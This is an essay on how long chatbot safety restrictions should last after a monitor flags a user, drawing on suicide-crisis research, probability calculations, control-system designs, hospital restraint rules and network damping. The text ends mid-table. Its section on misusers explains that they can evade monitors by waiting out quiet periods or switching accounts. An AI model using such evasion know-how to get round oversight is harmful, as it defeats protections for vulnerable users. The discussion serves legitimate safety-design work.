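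These numbers measure how fast some people moved from a thought to an attempt, not how long a crisis lasts, so they matter mainly for how soon a restriction has to start. A ten-minute restriction that began with the first thought would have ended before 43 of the 82 attempts in Innsbruck, and a two-hour one would have ended before nearly a quarter of the attempts in the Indian study. A real restriction would begin later, once the person had written something alarming, so the shares would differ. The studies also leave out everyone whose suicidal thoughts passed without an attempt, so they can't show how many flagged users are still in danger after ten minutes.

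The answers also depend on memory. Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed patients within three days of the attempt for this reason, but they acknowledge that patients may play down or exaggerate what happened. Patients who took longer than ten minutes also scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, averaging 17.2 compared with 13.1. If stronger intent makes death more likely, a study of survivors will include too many short crises.

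Interviews that reach further back have produced very different results. In *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year. Half had their first suicidal thoughts by age 15, and planning began a median of six years before the attempt. Some had prepared long in advance, for example by writing down passwords for relatives to find. A chatbot asked to help with such a list would probably not detect anything unusual.

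The two studies measured from different starting points, so their results don't really contradict each other. Deisenhammer and colleagues counted from the first suicidal thought in the current episode, and Heesen and colleagues from the first in the person's life. Someone could plan on and off for six years and still act within ten minutes of deciding. The Dutch group may also have had unusually long histories, since 25 of the 27 were receiving psychological care and 23 had made more than one attempt.

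### What hourly surveys found

Surveys on people's phones avoid much of the memory problem because people report how they feel at that moment. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, surveyed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients several times a day. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed by at least a standard deviation from the rating a few hours earlier. Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell, but they poorly predicted the next change in suicidal thoughts. Dana's apparent calm at noon is therefore limited evidence about the evening.

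Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, came closer to measuring how long a crisis lasts. They followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, collecting 20,255 surveys over 42 days. Participants rated their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so from 0 to 10. They answered five surveys a day, and on some days they also answered one every ten minutes for an hour.

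Ratings of 8 or more lasted about three hours on average, for both desire and intent. In a separate model, intent appeared to fade faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict later intent for only two or three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

The three-hour average depends heavily on how often the researchers surveyed people. Using only the surveys spaced hours apart, they estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours, compared with 1.4 hours using only the closely spaced ones. Widely spaced surveys miss the dips between them, but the closely spaced surveys came in bursts that ended after an hour, so the researchers had to use a model to estimate how longer episodes would have continued.

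The choice of estimate makes a large difference to a restriction. The model assumes that a severe state is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. On that assumption, this is the share of severe episodes that would still be going on when a restriction ended:

| Length of restriction | If the average is 1.4 hours | If it is 3 hours | If it is 9.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
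| 1 hour | 49% | 72% | 90% |
| 3 hours | 12% | 37% | 73% |
| 12 hours | Under 1% | 2% | 28% |

Even if the three-hour average is right, a three-hour restriction would end before more than a third of severe episodes did. A severe episode may also be followed by a moderate one instead of low desire. Even low desire may not last, since stretches of it averaged only 19 hours in this group before the ratings rose again.

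These participants were at much higher risk than a typical flagged user, and about two thirds had attempted suicide before. The study also didn't measure suicidal behaviour, so nobody knows how closely a few hours of high ratings match the hours in which a person might act. Direct estimates of duration are still uncommon. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 such survey projects and found that most examined whether known risk factors also predict suicidal thoughts over hours or days.

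### The weeks and months afterwards

An acute episode can end while the person stays vulnerable. About a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later, according to *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023).

The best evidence on this longer period comes from patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, surveyed 36 Norwegian patients five times a day for ten days after discharge. The patients reported suicidal thoughts in 49% of the surveys, and the average intensity of these thoughts didn't fall over the ten days. Eight patients reported none, but nothing the researchers had measured before discharge distinguished them from the rest.

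Suicides are most frequent soon after discharge from psychiatric hospital. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled rates of 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week and 2,060 in the first month, compared with about 494 over one to five years. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that the early figures are annual rates calculated from short periods. The first-week rate comes to about 57 deaths per 100,000 patients in that week, and the first-month rate to about 172 in that month.

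If the lower rate held for five years, there would be about 2,470 deaths per 100,000 patients, and the first month would account for roughly 7% of them. This is only a rough estimate because the numbers come from different groups of patients. But it suggests that the most dangerous month can account for a small share of the deaths because it is short. If a service dropped all caution after a month, most of the deaths would come later.

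Berge and colleagues found little that could show in advance who needs the longer caution. They studied all 140 adults in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving psychiatric care. The median time to death was 32 days. It would have been about 45 if the deaths had been spread evenly over the three months, so they were only moderately concentrated in the early weeks. Only older age predicted an earlier death; suicidal thoughts and a high risk rating in the doctor's last notes did not. The study had no comparison group of survivors, so it can't show whether the notes predicted who would die. A chatbot's monitor has much less information about Dana than a psychiatrist has about an inpatient, so its first score is unlikely to be a good guide to how long her restriction should last.

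Some people say when they might be in danger. *A Date With Death* discusses patients whose suicidal intent depends on a date or an event, often an anniversary. If Dana wrote that she would decide whether to kill herself after her performance review on Friday, a restriction that ended on Thursday would end too early, even if she had been calm all week. A service could keep a restriction in place until after a date the user has mentioned. Guessing at dates would work less well, because some patients have so many anniversaries that almost any day could be one.

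### Strong caution for hours, light caution for weeks

No single duration fits this evidence well. A three-hour restriction would cover many acute episodes but not the vulnerable weeks that follow. Extending it to three months would cover more of those weeks, but at full strength it would place a heavy burden on the majority of flagged users, who were never at risk.

The findings support two stages instead. For the first several hours, the careful model could answer everything Dana sends, including the overtime questions, and check how she is doing. For some weeks after that, the usual model could answer, with a stored note that affects its replies only if she mentions suicide again or asks about something like medication doses. The note would resemble OpenAI's safety summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a period it chose with clinicians' advice but has not published. No chatbot trial has tested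 this arrangement. It is inferred from studies of patients and survivors, most of whom were in far more danger than the average person whose message triggers a monitor.

Strong caution in the first hours does not require reducing contact. In the Innsbruck study, 83% of patients were alone when the idea of suicide came to them, but 77% had some contact with another person before the attempt, usually by telephone. Of those, a quarter told the other person they wished to die, and another 40% felt they had at least hinted at it. Many people in a short crisis therefore reach out to someone, and for some users that may be a chatbot. Pausing the account would cut off this contact when it could matter most, so it seems better for the model to keep talking, with care, during the first stage.

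The second stage has risks too, because a mistaken note about Dana could distort answers for weeks. That is a reason to keep the note's effects narrow and let her correct it.

### Violence

The duration of violent intent is harder to measure. People planning an attack have reasons not to report it in a survey, so researchers usually have to reconstruct the timing afterwards.

Threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a particular person may carry out an attack, looks for signs such as a grievance, a chosen target and practical preparation. These can persist while the person makes no new threats. Someone who wrote about revenge in March could still be preparing in May without having written anything alarming in April. The March warning would then stay relevant for as long as the grievance and the plan lasted, which could be months.

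By contrast, a user who writes in an outburst that he could strangle his brother for selling their late mother's piano may well have calmed down by the morning. A monitor might give his message the same score as one from someone with a plan, although his calls for an evening of caution and the other for much longer. The content of the message, such as whether it mentions a place or a time, is probably a better guide than the score to how long a restriction should last.

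OpenAI's tests weakly suggest that context from earlier chats matters especially for violence. Its safety updates helped more across several conversations than within a single long one when the danger was harm to others, but the reverse was true for suicide and self-harm. Violent intent may more often become clear over several separate chats. Or ChatGPT may have handled violence worse across conversations before the updates, and so had more room to improve.

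### Why a quiet week proves little about a misuser

A person who wants help with malware may be motivated by money, and unlike a crisis that fades, that motive can last as long as there is money to be made. A service has to judge from behaviour whether such a user has given up, and the most obvious sign is that they no longer make risky requests.

How much a week without risky requests proves depends on whether the user is trying to look harmless. If a persistent misuser who isn't trying to hide sends a risky request on one day in five, the chance of a quiet week is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Someone who has stopped will almost always have a quiet week, so a quiet week is nearly five times as likely from that person. If the service began with even odds that the user had stopped, a quiet week would raise the probability to about 83%.

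Now suppose misusers know that a quiet week ends the restriction, and nine out of ten of them wait it out. A quiet week is then only 1.1 times as likely from someone who has stopped, so it is almost no help in telling the two groups apart, and the service can be only about 53% sure that the person has stopped. A longer restriction would help only if it lasted longer than misusers were willing to wait, and it would also hold back the security researcher whom the monitor had flagged by mistake.

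A misuser may not even have to wait, because they can stay quiet on one account while making daily requests on another, or on a different company's chatbot. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as approval for legitimate security work, can be more informative than another quiet week. Dana's case is different because, although she might say she is fine to avoid more questions, she probably isn't pacing her messages to outlast a timer.

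### Hazards in the conversation itself

Some dangers come from text in the conversation and don't fade with time. Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet that gives the wrong maximum dose for a medicine. If the model relies on the leaflet, its answers will be as dangerous next month as today. A 24-hour restriction on medication questions would only postpone the problem.

On the other hand, the danger could end within a minute if someone corrected the number. The restriction should therefore depend on whether the model can still read the false claim. Deleting the leaflet may not be enough, because the dose may also appear in the model's own replies, a summary, or a saved memory. A summary could make matters worse by keeping the number but omitting that it came from an unreliable leaflet.

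The same reasoning applies to a user's false claims about themselves. If someone claims to be a nurse and the service later finds that this is untrue, every answer that relied on the claim needs to be reviewed, however old the claim is. Harmful instructions that the model has already written also remain a danger while they are in the conversation, because the user can ask the model to continue or improve them. Removing them stops the model from building on them but doesn't affect any copy the user has saved.

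## Should a restriction end after a fixed time or when the evidence changes?

Some dangers last much longer than others, so no single time limit suits them all. That is a reason to end a restriction when the evidence changes. But the evidence can be misleading or may never appear, and a time limit at least guarantees that the restriction ends. A service can combine the two, as US hospitals and the Tokyo Stock Exchange already do in different ways.

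### The case for a timer

A fixed timeout lets everyone know in advance when the restriction will end. A service could tell Dana that the careful model will answer until 3 p.m., and an auditor could check this by comparing two timestamps, without reading her messages. A monitor's mistakes also can't prolong the restriction. The novelist whose murder scene scores 0.8 on every turn would still get the usual model back on time.

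A timer is also better for privacy because it needs no further monitoring, and it is sometimes unavoidable. During OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who look for child sexual abuse material, the user can't chat as usual, so OpenAI gets little new evidence for deciding when to end the pause.

The main objection to a fixed time is that any single length will be too short for some flagged users in danger and too long for those who are only tired.

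Supporters of timers can reply that if the monitor keeps running, it can restore a restriction that ended too early. The hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of people at risk would probably flag such a person again on the next turn, so the mistake would often last only one turn with the usual model. This is a good reply when one turn matters little, but a poor one if Dana's next question is about a lethal dose or if she has stopped writing anything the monitor would notice.

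### The case for waiting for evidence

If a restriction ends when the evidence changes, its length can depend on the person's condition. If Dana really is just tired, she could have the usual model back within a few turns, while someone in a crisis would stay with the careful one. The service also wouldn't have to guess how long a severe episode lasts, which estimates put at anywhere from 1.4 to 9.5 hours.

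Ending a restriction when the evidence changes can also match its length to the hazard. A restriction caused by a wrong dose in a pasted leaflet, for example, could end as soon as someone corrected the number.

The careful model can itself make Dana's messages look calm, as in the feedback cycle that causes flapping. She may also have learned that saying "I'm fine" stops the questions. Evidence is still useful, but the service needs more of it before it ends the restriction.

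### How many clean turns are enough?

A turn is clean if the monitor doesn't flag it. Just after the trigger, 14% of flagged users are at risk. Assume that on each turn, a person at risk remains at risk with probability 0.9, and anyone else becomes at risk with probability 0.001. The monitor still flags 80% of people at risk and 5% of the rest, so a turn is clean for 20% of people at risk and 95% of everyone else.

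The service updates its estimate in two steps. It first allows for people changing between turns:

0.139 × 0.9 + 0.861 × 0.001 = 0.126

Then it uses the clean turn:

(0.126 × 0.2) / (0.126 × 0.2 + 0.874 × 0.95) = 0.029

One clean turn therefore lowers the risk from 14% to 2.9%, and a second lowers it to 0.6%. Of the 575 flagged users in the original example, about 457 would have two clean turns immediately after the flag, and about 3 of those would be at risk. A two-turn timer would release all 575, including about 66 at risk.

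Nearly all of this drop comes from the monitor rather than from people recovering. Even if nobody's state changed, the risk would still fall to 3.3% after one clean turn and 0.7% after two.

The result depends far more on how often people at risk produce clean turns. Someone who hides their distress might do so 60% of the time. If the restriction makes everyone sound calm, they might do so as often as anyone else:

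| Chance of a clean turn for a person at risk | Risk after one | Risk after two | Clean turns until risk is below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 60% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 4 |
| 95%, the same as for others | 12.6% | 11.4% | 24 |

In the last row, a clean turn provides no information, so the risk falls only because people recover. Each turn multiplies the risk by 0.899 and adds 0.001, so it levels off at about 1% no matter how long the service waits.

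The same is true of a fixed timeout, because it does not use the monitor's results even when they are informative. It would have to run for 24 turns to bring the risk below 2%. Those turns would take more than ten hours at the average pace that Yan and colleagues found among ChatGPT users.

Real monitors probably belong somewhere between the top and bottom rows. The calculation treats the monitor's errors as independent. If they are correlated, a second clean turn adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. The 0.9 is also a guess. It implies that people stay at risk for ten turns on average, which might be reasonable if they write every half hour but would be far too optimistic if they send ten messages in five minutes. A service should therefore tie recovery to clock time rather than turns.

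### Weighing an early release against a late one

The 2% target isn't a neutral choice, because it implies a view about which mistake is worse. Suppose that leaving a person at risk without the restriction for one more turn does R times as much harm as restricting someone who isn't at risk. If the current risk is p, keeping the restriction is worthwhile when:

p × R > 1 − p

Rearranging gives the point at which to release:

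p < 1 / (1 + R)

A 2% target means that early release is 49 times as harmful as late release. The next table compares several values of R, assuming that every turn since the trigger has been clean:

| Harm of early release compared with late release | Release when risk is below | Turns if clean turns are informative | Turns if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 49 times | 2% | 2 | 24 |
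| 99 times | 1% | 2 | 68 |
| 199 times | 0.5% | 3 | Never |

If clean turns are informative, people who disagree widely about the harms would still lift Dana's restriction within two turns of each other. Otherwise, some would lift it after four turns and others would never lift it. A service would probably gain more from finding better evidence than from arguing about the exact value of R.

The ratio also depends on the restriction. The careful model inconveniences a tired user only slightly, so R is large and a low target makes sense. An account pause burdens the user much more, which lowers R. If the pause also cuts someone in a crisis off from a conversation that was helping, it may do them more harm than good, and then no level of risk would justify it.

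The formula compares only the effects of keeping or lifting the restriction for one more turn. It leaves out any harm from the switch itself, such as Dana's irritation at another change of tone. If that harm is real, the service should wait until the risk is somewhat lower before lifting the restriction, so that it is less likely to have to restrict her again.

### How the Simplex architecture returns control

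Engineers have faced the same problem with machines that switch to a safer controller. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine and hands control to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a rover with a simple controller that brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The simple controller has to take over while the nearest obstacle is still farther away than the stopping distance.

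Researchers paid much less attention to handing control back. According to Phan and colleagues, the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control forever once it has taken over, so the rover would be safe but would never reach its destination. They propose two tests for returning control. The decision module can simulate the main controller for a set number of steps and hand back control if no new switch would occur, or it can require the machine to be a set distance inside the switching boundary. Both are stricter than checking that the original trigger has gone. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

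*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a more exact rule, which they tested on drones. It defines a safe set of states and a smaller, "safer" set inside it. The main controller regains control only in the safer set, from which no controller could leave the safe set within two check periods. The main controller therefore keeps control for at least one period after each return, and the decision module always has time to step in again.

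In their proof, safety requires only that the simple controller keep the machine in the safe set. To guarantee that the main controller returns, the simple one must also be able to bring the machine into the safer set in a finite time. A designer can satisfy the first condition and forget the second. A chatbot restriction could have the same fault if its release condition required something that Dana's ordinary messages never provide, such as an explicit statement that she feels well.

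A newer version, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), uses a Lyapunov function for the return test. The simple controller has a certified region where the function's value is at most c, and control returns when the value is at most α × c. Because the function is quadratic, α = 0.25 would require the machine to get back to a region half as wide in every direction.

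None of these guarantees applies to Dana. The rule in SOTER relies on a limit to how far a machine can move between two checks, but a person's state can change by any amount between two messages. Applied strictly, the rule would never lift her restriction, because even in a calm conversation the next message could reveal a crisis. A service therefore has to accept a low probability of danger. Nobody has verified that the careful model is a safe controller, either. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that even for machines, engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

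The simulation test is still worth borrowing. Instead of only scoring the usual model's unsent drafts, the service could have another model play Dana and continue the conversation from each draft. It would restore the usual model only if these continuations rarely led back to danger. But the test depends on simulating Dana accurately. If the simulated Dana were too easily comforted, the service would lift the restriction too soon.

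### Trial requests in software circuit breakers

Software engineers use a less demanding test when one program depends on another that has stopped working. A circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, blocks requests to the faulty service so that they don't pile up and slow its recovery. As Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* explains, it has three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
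- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects requests immediately and starts a timer.
- **Half-open:** when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few requests through. If enough in a row succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The timer therefore sets only when the test runs, and the restriction ends if the test succeeds. The timer can be short because a failed test does little harm. The default is five seconds in Microsoft's tools for its .NET programming platform.

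For Dana, a half-open state could mean that the usual model answers her next few messages while the monitor watches more closely, and the careful model returns if the monitor flags any of them. The length of this trial matters because the monitor makes mistakes. With a 5% chance of a false flag on each turn, a user who isn't at risk would pass a three-turn trial 86% of the time but a ten-turn trial only 60% of the time.

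Choosing the trial is a harder problem, because the safest trials tend to be the least informative. When a database fails a test request, the program can try again later, but if the trial fails with Dana, a person in danger has received a worse answer. A service could reduce the harm by letting the usual model answer only harmless questions, such as the one about overtime. However, Dana could ask about overtime in the same way whether or not she was in danger, so a successful trial would be almost no evidence that she was safe.

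Microsoft describes an alternative in which the breaker checks the faulty service's health directly instead of waiting for the timer. Similarly, the careful model could ask Dana plainly how she is now and whether she still has the thoughts she mentioned. Her answer might not be truthful, but it would be about the danger itself, and the service wouldn't have to expose her to the usual model first. Asking once before lifting the restriction also seems better than asking on every turn, which would teach her that saying "I'm fine" ends the restriction.

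### Changing the restriction as a person calms down

Simplex and circuit breakers each have two modes, restricted and normal. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a system for people in distress that has several modes. The system, a robot called RESET, spent a month in the calming room of a US public school with students from kindergarten to fifth grade. It could make small talk, lead breathing exercises, encourage children to explore the room, or draw and tell stories with them.

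Each activity had its own monitor with its own limits on what the robot could say. A supervising monitor chose or stopped the activity according to the child's state. It relied less on the child's words than on long silences, repeated refusals, rapid changes of topic and fixation on one subject. If a child was fixated, for example, it could switch the activity from conversation to breathing.

Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that safety limits near a crisis should depend on its phase. Open questions can help a calm child but make things worse for an overwhelmed one, who may need fewer words, slower pacing or silence. The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child, which would be rude in ordinary conversation.

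For Dana, this could add a step between the hours of strong caution and the weeks of light caution. Once the careful model had asked about her safety, it could help with the spreadsheet without asking again. Each step would remove only the precautions she no longer needed, so a mistaken step would do less harm than mistakenly removing them all at once.

The evidence for this is thin. Ramnauth and colleagues present their deployments as examples of what such a system can do, not as proof that it works better than another, and they didn't test when to change phases. They also point out that a monitor can enforce only limits that depend on things it can detect. A robot with a camera and a microphone can detect that a child in front of it has gone silent, but a chatbot can't tell whether Dana has stopped typing because she is crying or because she is making lunch.

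### Trading halts that run for a fixed time

US stock exchanges mostly use timers to end trading halts. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index before 3:25 p.m. halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts took effect on four days in March 2020, according to a list published at the time by the stockbroker TD Ameritrade. Under a separate rule for single stocks, trading in a stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of its permitted band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds.

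A fixed time is useful for a trading halt because thousands of traders need to know when the market will reopen so that they can all be ready. This reason doesn't apply to Dana's chatbot restriction, which affects only her.

Researchers disagree about whether pauses calm trading. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared price movements in US stocks after the five-minute pauses were introduced with similar movements from before. Prices became more informative during a pause, but afterwards they were more volatile and the stocks were harder to trade. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, studied a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on European exchanges and found significantly lower volatility after a halt, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

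The Tokyo Stock Exchange's rule for ending a trading pause depends partly on evidence. When orders would push a stock's price outside its permitted range, trades stop but traders can still place orders. The pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price back into the range. If they don't, the exchange widens the range every three minutes until it includes the price. On March 13, 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen at 9:00. They began trading at 9:09, at 5,926 yen, after the exchange had widened the range three times.

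Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable companies in Tokyo from 2014 to 2021. Paused stocks were already more volatile than the others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They instead relied on Tokyo setting its limits in yen. A limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen share, so the same percentage movement can pause one stock and not the other for reasons unrelated to the news.

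In the study, trading pauses, which lasted a median of three minutes at the morning opening, reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The benefit was smaller for very volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, and these are the conditions in which people most want a pause to work.

None of these studies compared a fixed pause with an evidence-based one on the same exchange, so they don't show that ending on evidence makes Tokyo's pauses work better. They also cover different exchanges, kinds of stock and times of day. Kasahara and Yamada think the difference between their result and Hautsch and Horvath's may come from the method, because comparing periods before and after a new rule can pick up other changes in the market.

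A restriction that ends when the evidence changes needs a source of new evidence while it is in force, and Tokyo's rule has one. Traders can keep placing orders, and the exchange uses those orders to decide when to resume trading. In Dana's case, the careful model keeps new evidence coming in by continuing the conversation, while a full account pause would cut it off.

The gradual widening is harder to copy. When a company has announced terrible results, a much lower share price may be correct, and the exchange eventually has to accept it. But the service has no reason to accept a higher risk than it did at the start if Dana still seems to be in danger after three hours.

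### Restraint orders in hospitals

US hospitals must follow a rule that uses both time and evidence. It covers restraint, such as holding a patient down, and seclusion, or confining a patient alone in a room. These are far more severe than any chatbot restriction, but hospitals also impose them because someone may be in immediate danger, and must then decide when that danger has passed.

eCFR's *Condition of participation* (section 482.13 of title 42 of the federal regulations) currently limits each order for restraint or seclusion to manage violent or self-destructive behaviour to four hours for adults, two hours for patients aged 9 to 17 and one hour for younger children. Staff can renew an order within these limits for up to 24 hours in total. After that, a doctor or other authorized practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new one.

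The time limit in a restraint order is a maximum. Staff must end the restraint "at the earliest possible time", even if the order hasn't expired. If an adult is calm twenty minutes into a four-hour order, the remaining time doesn't justify continuing.

Other requirements help staff carry out this duty. A trained nurse or a practitioner must see the patient in person within an hour, partly to decide whether to continue the restraint. Staff must learn which changes in behaviour show that restraint is no longer necessary, and record why they continued it. The hospital can't write a standing order that lets staff restrain a patient whenever they think it necessary.

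Under this rule, a hospital restraint order lapses unless someone renews it. A latched restriction on a chatbot account stays until someone decides to lift it, so the user may be locked out for weeks if everyone is too busy to review the account.

Renewal can become a formality, though. An adult could spend 24 hours in restraint under six consecutive four-hour orders. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Time Limits* permits renewals by telephone during that period, but then requires an examination and a second physician's opinion before restraint can continue. Someone who didn't make the original decision may be more willing to reverse it.

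The rule also depends on staff who can watch the patient, such as a nurse who sees clenched fists relax. A monitor has only Dana's text. A chatbot service could copy the time limits more easily than the observation, but the rule relies on both.

### Combining a minimum, a test, a maximum and a review

OpenAI's extra checks for hacking and biology already use both a timer and evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published a maximum duration. Anthropic's sticky routing uses only a timer.

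A fuller rule for Dana might look like this:

1. The careful model answers for at least three turns.
2. After that, the usual model returns once the estimated risk is below 2%.
3. If that hasn't happened within four hours, a person reviews the conversation.
4. The reviewer lifts the restriction, narrows it, or extends it to a new deadline and records the reason.

The numbers are only illustrative, and no published trial has tested such a rule on chatbot users.

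The minimum duration prevents a single "I'm fine" from ending the restriction. It adds little delay, because the evidence test would usually need two turns without warning signs anyway. It also limits how often the restriction can switch on and off, but it should delay only the lifting of a restriction, so that protection can return immediately.

The evidence test accounts for most of the separation between people who are still at risk and those who are not. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the service lifts a restriction after two consecutive turns that the monitor doesn't flag. If the hypothetical monitor's errors are independent, then after six turns about 84% of the people who remained at risk throughout would still be restricted, compared with about one in 2,000 of those who were never at risk.

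So most people who reach the deadline are probably either in real danger or having a conversation that the monitor consistently misclassifies, like the novelist's. Scoring more turns with the same monitor won't distinguish the two cases, but a person who reads the conversation often can. The deadline is therefore a sensible point for human review, and waiting until then should keep the number of reviews manageable.

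The service shouldn't automatically stop using the careful model when the maximum time is reached. If severe suicidal episodes last three hours on average, about a quarter of them will outlast a four-hour limit. But the service still needs a default for when no reviewer is available, and it can choose one by comparing the harm of ending a restriction too early with the harm of ending it too late. An account pause should be replaced by a lighter restriction, such as the careful model, because a needless pause does so much harm. The careful model could stay in place until someone reads the conversation, as long as Dana can still get help with her overtime.

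Later flags also shouldn't postpone the deadline. *Circuit breaker pattern*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, warns programmers not to let later calls keep extending a breaker's expiry time. If each new flag restarted Dana's four hours, a monitor that kept wrongly flagging her spreadsheet could postpone the review indefinitely. The review should come four hours after the first flag, even if the reviewer then decides to continue the restriction.

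Human review also has a drawback, because someone has to read a private conversation about suicide that Dana might never have started if she had expected a stranger to see it. The service could tell her about the review beforehand and show the reviewer only the relevant part. Reviewers would also need to be able to impose or lift a restriction. AWS recommends that administrators be able to force a circuit breaker open or closed, and Microsoft recommends a manual reset when recovery times vary a great deal, as they do for people in crisis.

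The rule must also cover what happens if Dana closes her laptop after the alarming message. Her silence doesn't count as a clean turn, because the service learns almost nothing from it about how she is. The careful model doesn't restrict her while she is away, so it can wait and give the first answer when she returns. If she comes back on Thursday with another question about overtime, the service could ask once how she has been, then run the evidence test as usual while it helps her with the formula.

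## Should repeated triggers make a restriction last longer?

A restriction with a minimum, an evidence test and a deadline works the same way on a user's fifth trigger as on the first. That seems too forgiving of someone who asks for malware, waits for the restriction to end and asks again. One way to account for earlier triggers is a decaying penalty, a score that rises with each trigger and shrinks over time. Internet routers have used decaying penalties since 1995, and for years the penalties cut off networks that had failed only once.

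### How points turn into minutes

Each trigger adds a fixed number of points, and the total halves every H minutes, where H is the half-life. The restriction starts when the total rises above one threshold and ends when it falls below a lower one, so the rule has hysteresis built in. If the total is P when the triggers stop and the lower threshold is L, the restriction lasts:

H × log₂(P / L)

Cisco's default settings for routers add 1,000 points each time a route disappears. The restriction starts at 2,000 points and ends at 750, and the half-life is 15 minutes. From 3,000 points, the total falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. (Three triggers reach 3,000 only if they come almost together. If they are two minutes apart, the total is 2,743, which takes 28 minutes to clear.)

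Doubling the points adds only one half-life to the suppression, so 6,000 points lead to 45 minutes and 12,000 lead to an hour, the longest that Cisco's defaults allow. Repeated triggers therefore lengthen the restriction, but much less than proportionally.

The half-life also determines which triggers add up. If they come every d minutes, the total just after each one settles at:

points per trigger / (1 − 2^(−d/H))

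With a trigger every 15 minutes, the total approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), the internet standard for this method, therefore recommends a half-life considerably longer than the interval between failures.

That advice is hard to apply to a chatbot. If the half-life were a day, someone who asked for malware once a week would lose over 99% of their points between requests. With a half-life of two weeks, weekly requests could build up to 3.4 times the points for a single request, but half the points from Dana's one bad night would still be on her record two weeks later. Villamizar and colleagues describe a compromise that uses two sets of settings. Fast decay with a low threshold catches sudden bursts, while slow decay with a higher threshold catches milder trouble that keeps coming back.

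### How one failure led to an hour of suppression

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. When a link fails, the network behind it withdraws the route, then announces it again when the link recovers. In the early 1990s, unstable links produced so many of these updates that some routers failed under the load, which put more load on the others. Engineers designed route flap damping to ignore an unstable route until it had stabilised. Villamizar and colleagues circulated a first draft in 1993, the first working versions appeared in 1995, and the standard followed in 1998.

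They wanted a route with a good record to recover from an occasional failure without delay. But Zhang, Pei and colleagues report in *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping* that by 1998 an observer had seen a single withdrawal and re-announcement in Europe cause routers in North America to suppress the route.

In *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) explained why. Routers receive information about a failure at different times. A router that loses its direct route switches to a detour through a neighbour that hasn't yet received the update, and announces the detour. When that detour fails too, the router tries another.

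In their worked example, five routers are all linked to one another, and a sixth, X, gets its information from just one of them. When the destination drops out once, X's neighbour announces three useless detours and then a withdrawal. With Cisco's defaults, X adds 500 points for each detour and 1,000 for the withdrawal. After decay, the total is just under 2,500, which is enough for X to suppress the route. When the destination comes back, X ignores it for at least 15 minutes, even though X has no other way to reach it. With the settings that RIPE, a forum of European network operators, recommended at the time, a single withdrawal could cause a route to be suppressed for up to an hour.

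In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, these echoes explained only 30% of the delay after a single failure. The releases caused further delay, because a router that resumed using a route announced the change, and its neighbours then penalised the route again. At one simulated router seven hops from the fault, the penalty should have cleared after about 2,000 seconds, but announcements from other routers kept raising it, and the route returned only after 5,000 seconds.

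Damping worked more as its designers intended when a link failed many times. The router next to the link suppressed the route, so no more changes reached the rest of the network, and the other timers ran out without setting off new announcements. Damping was most excessive for networks that had failed only once or a few times.

### Fewer suppressions, but no short ones

In 2006 RIPE advised against damping because the default settings could do more harm than good, and many operators turned it off. It became usable again after researchers measured which routes caused the trouble. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, describe a week in 2010 when 3% of address blocks produced 36% of the messages at one router. A higher starting threshold could single out the worst of them:

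| Threshold to start | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in updates | Shortest suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
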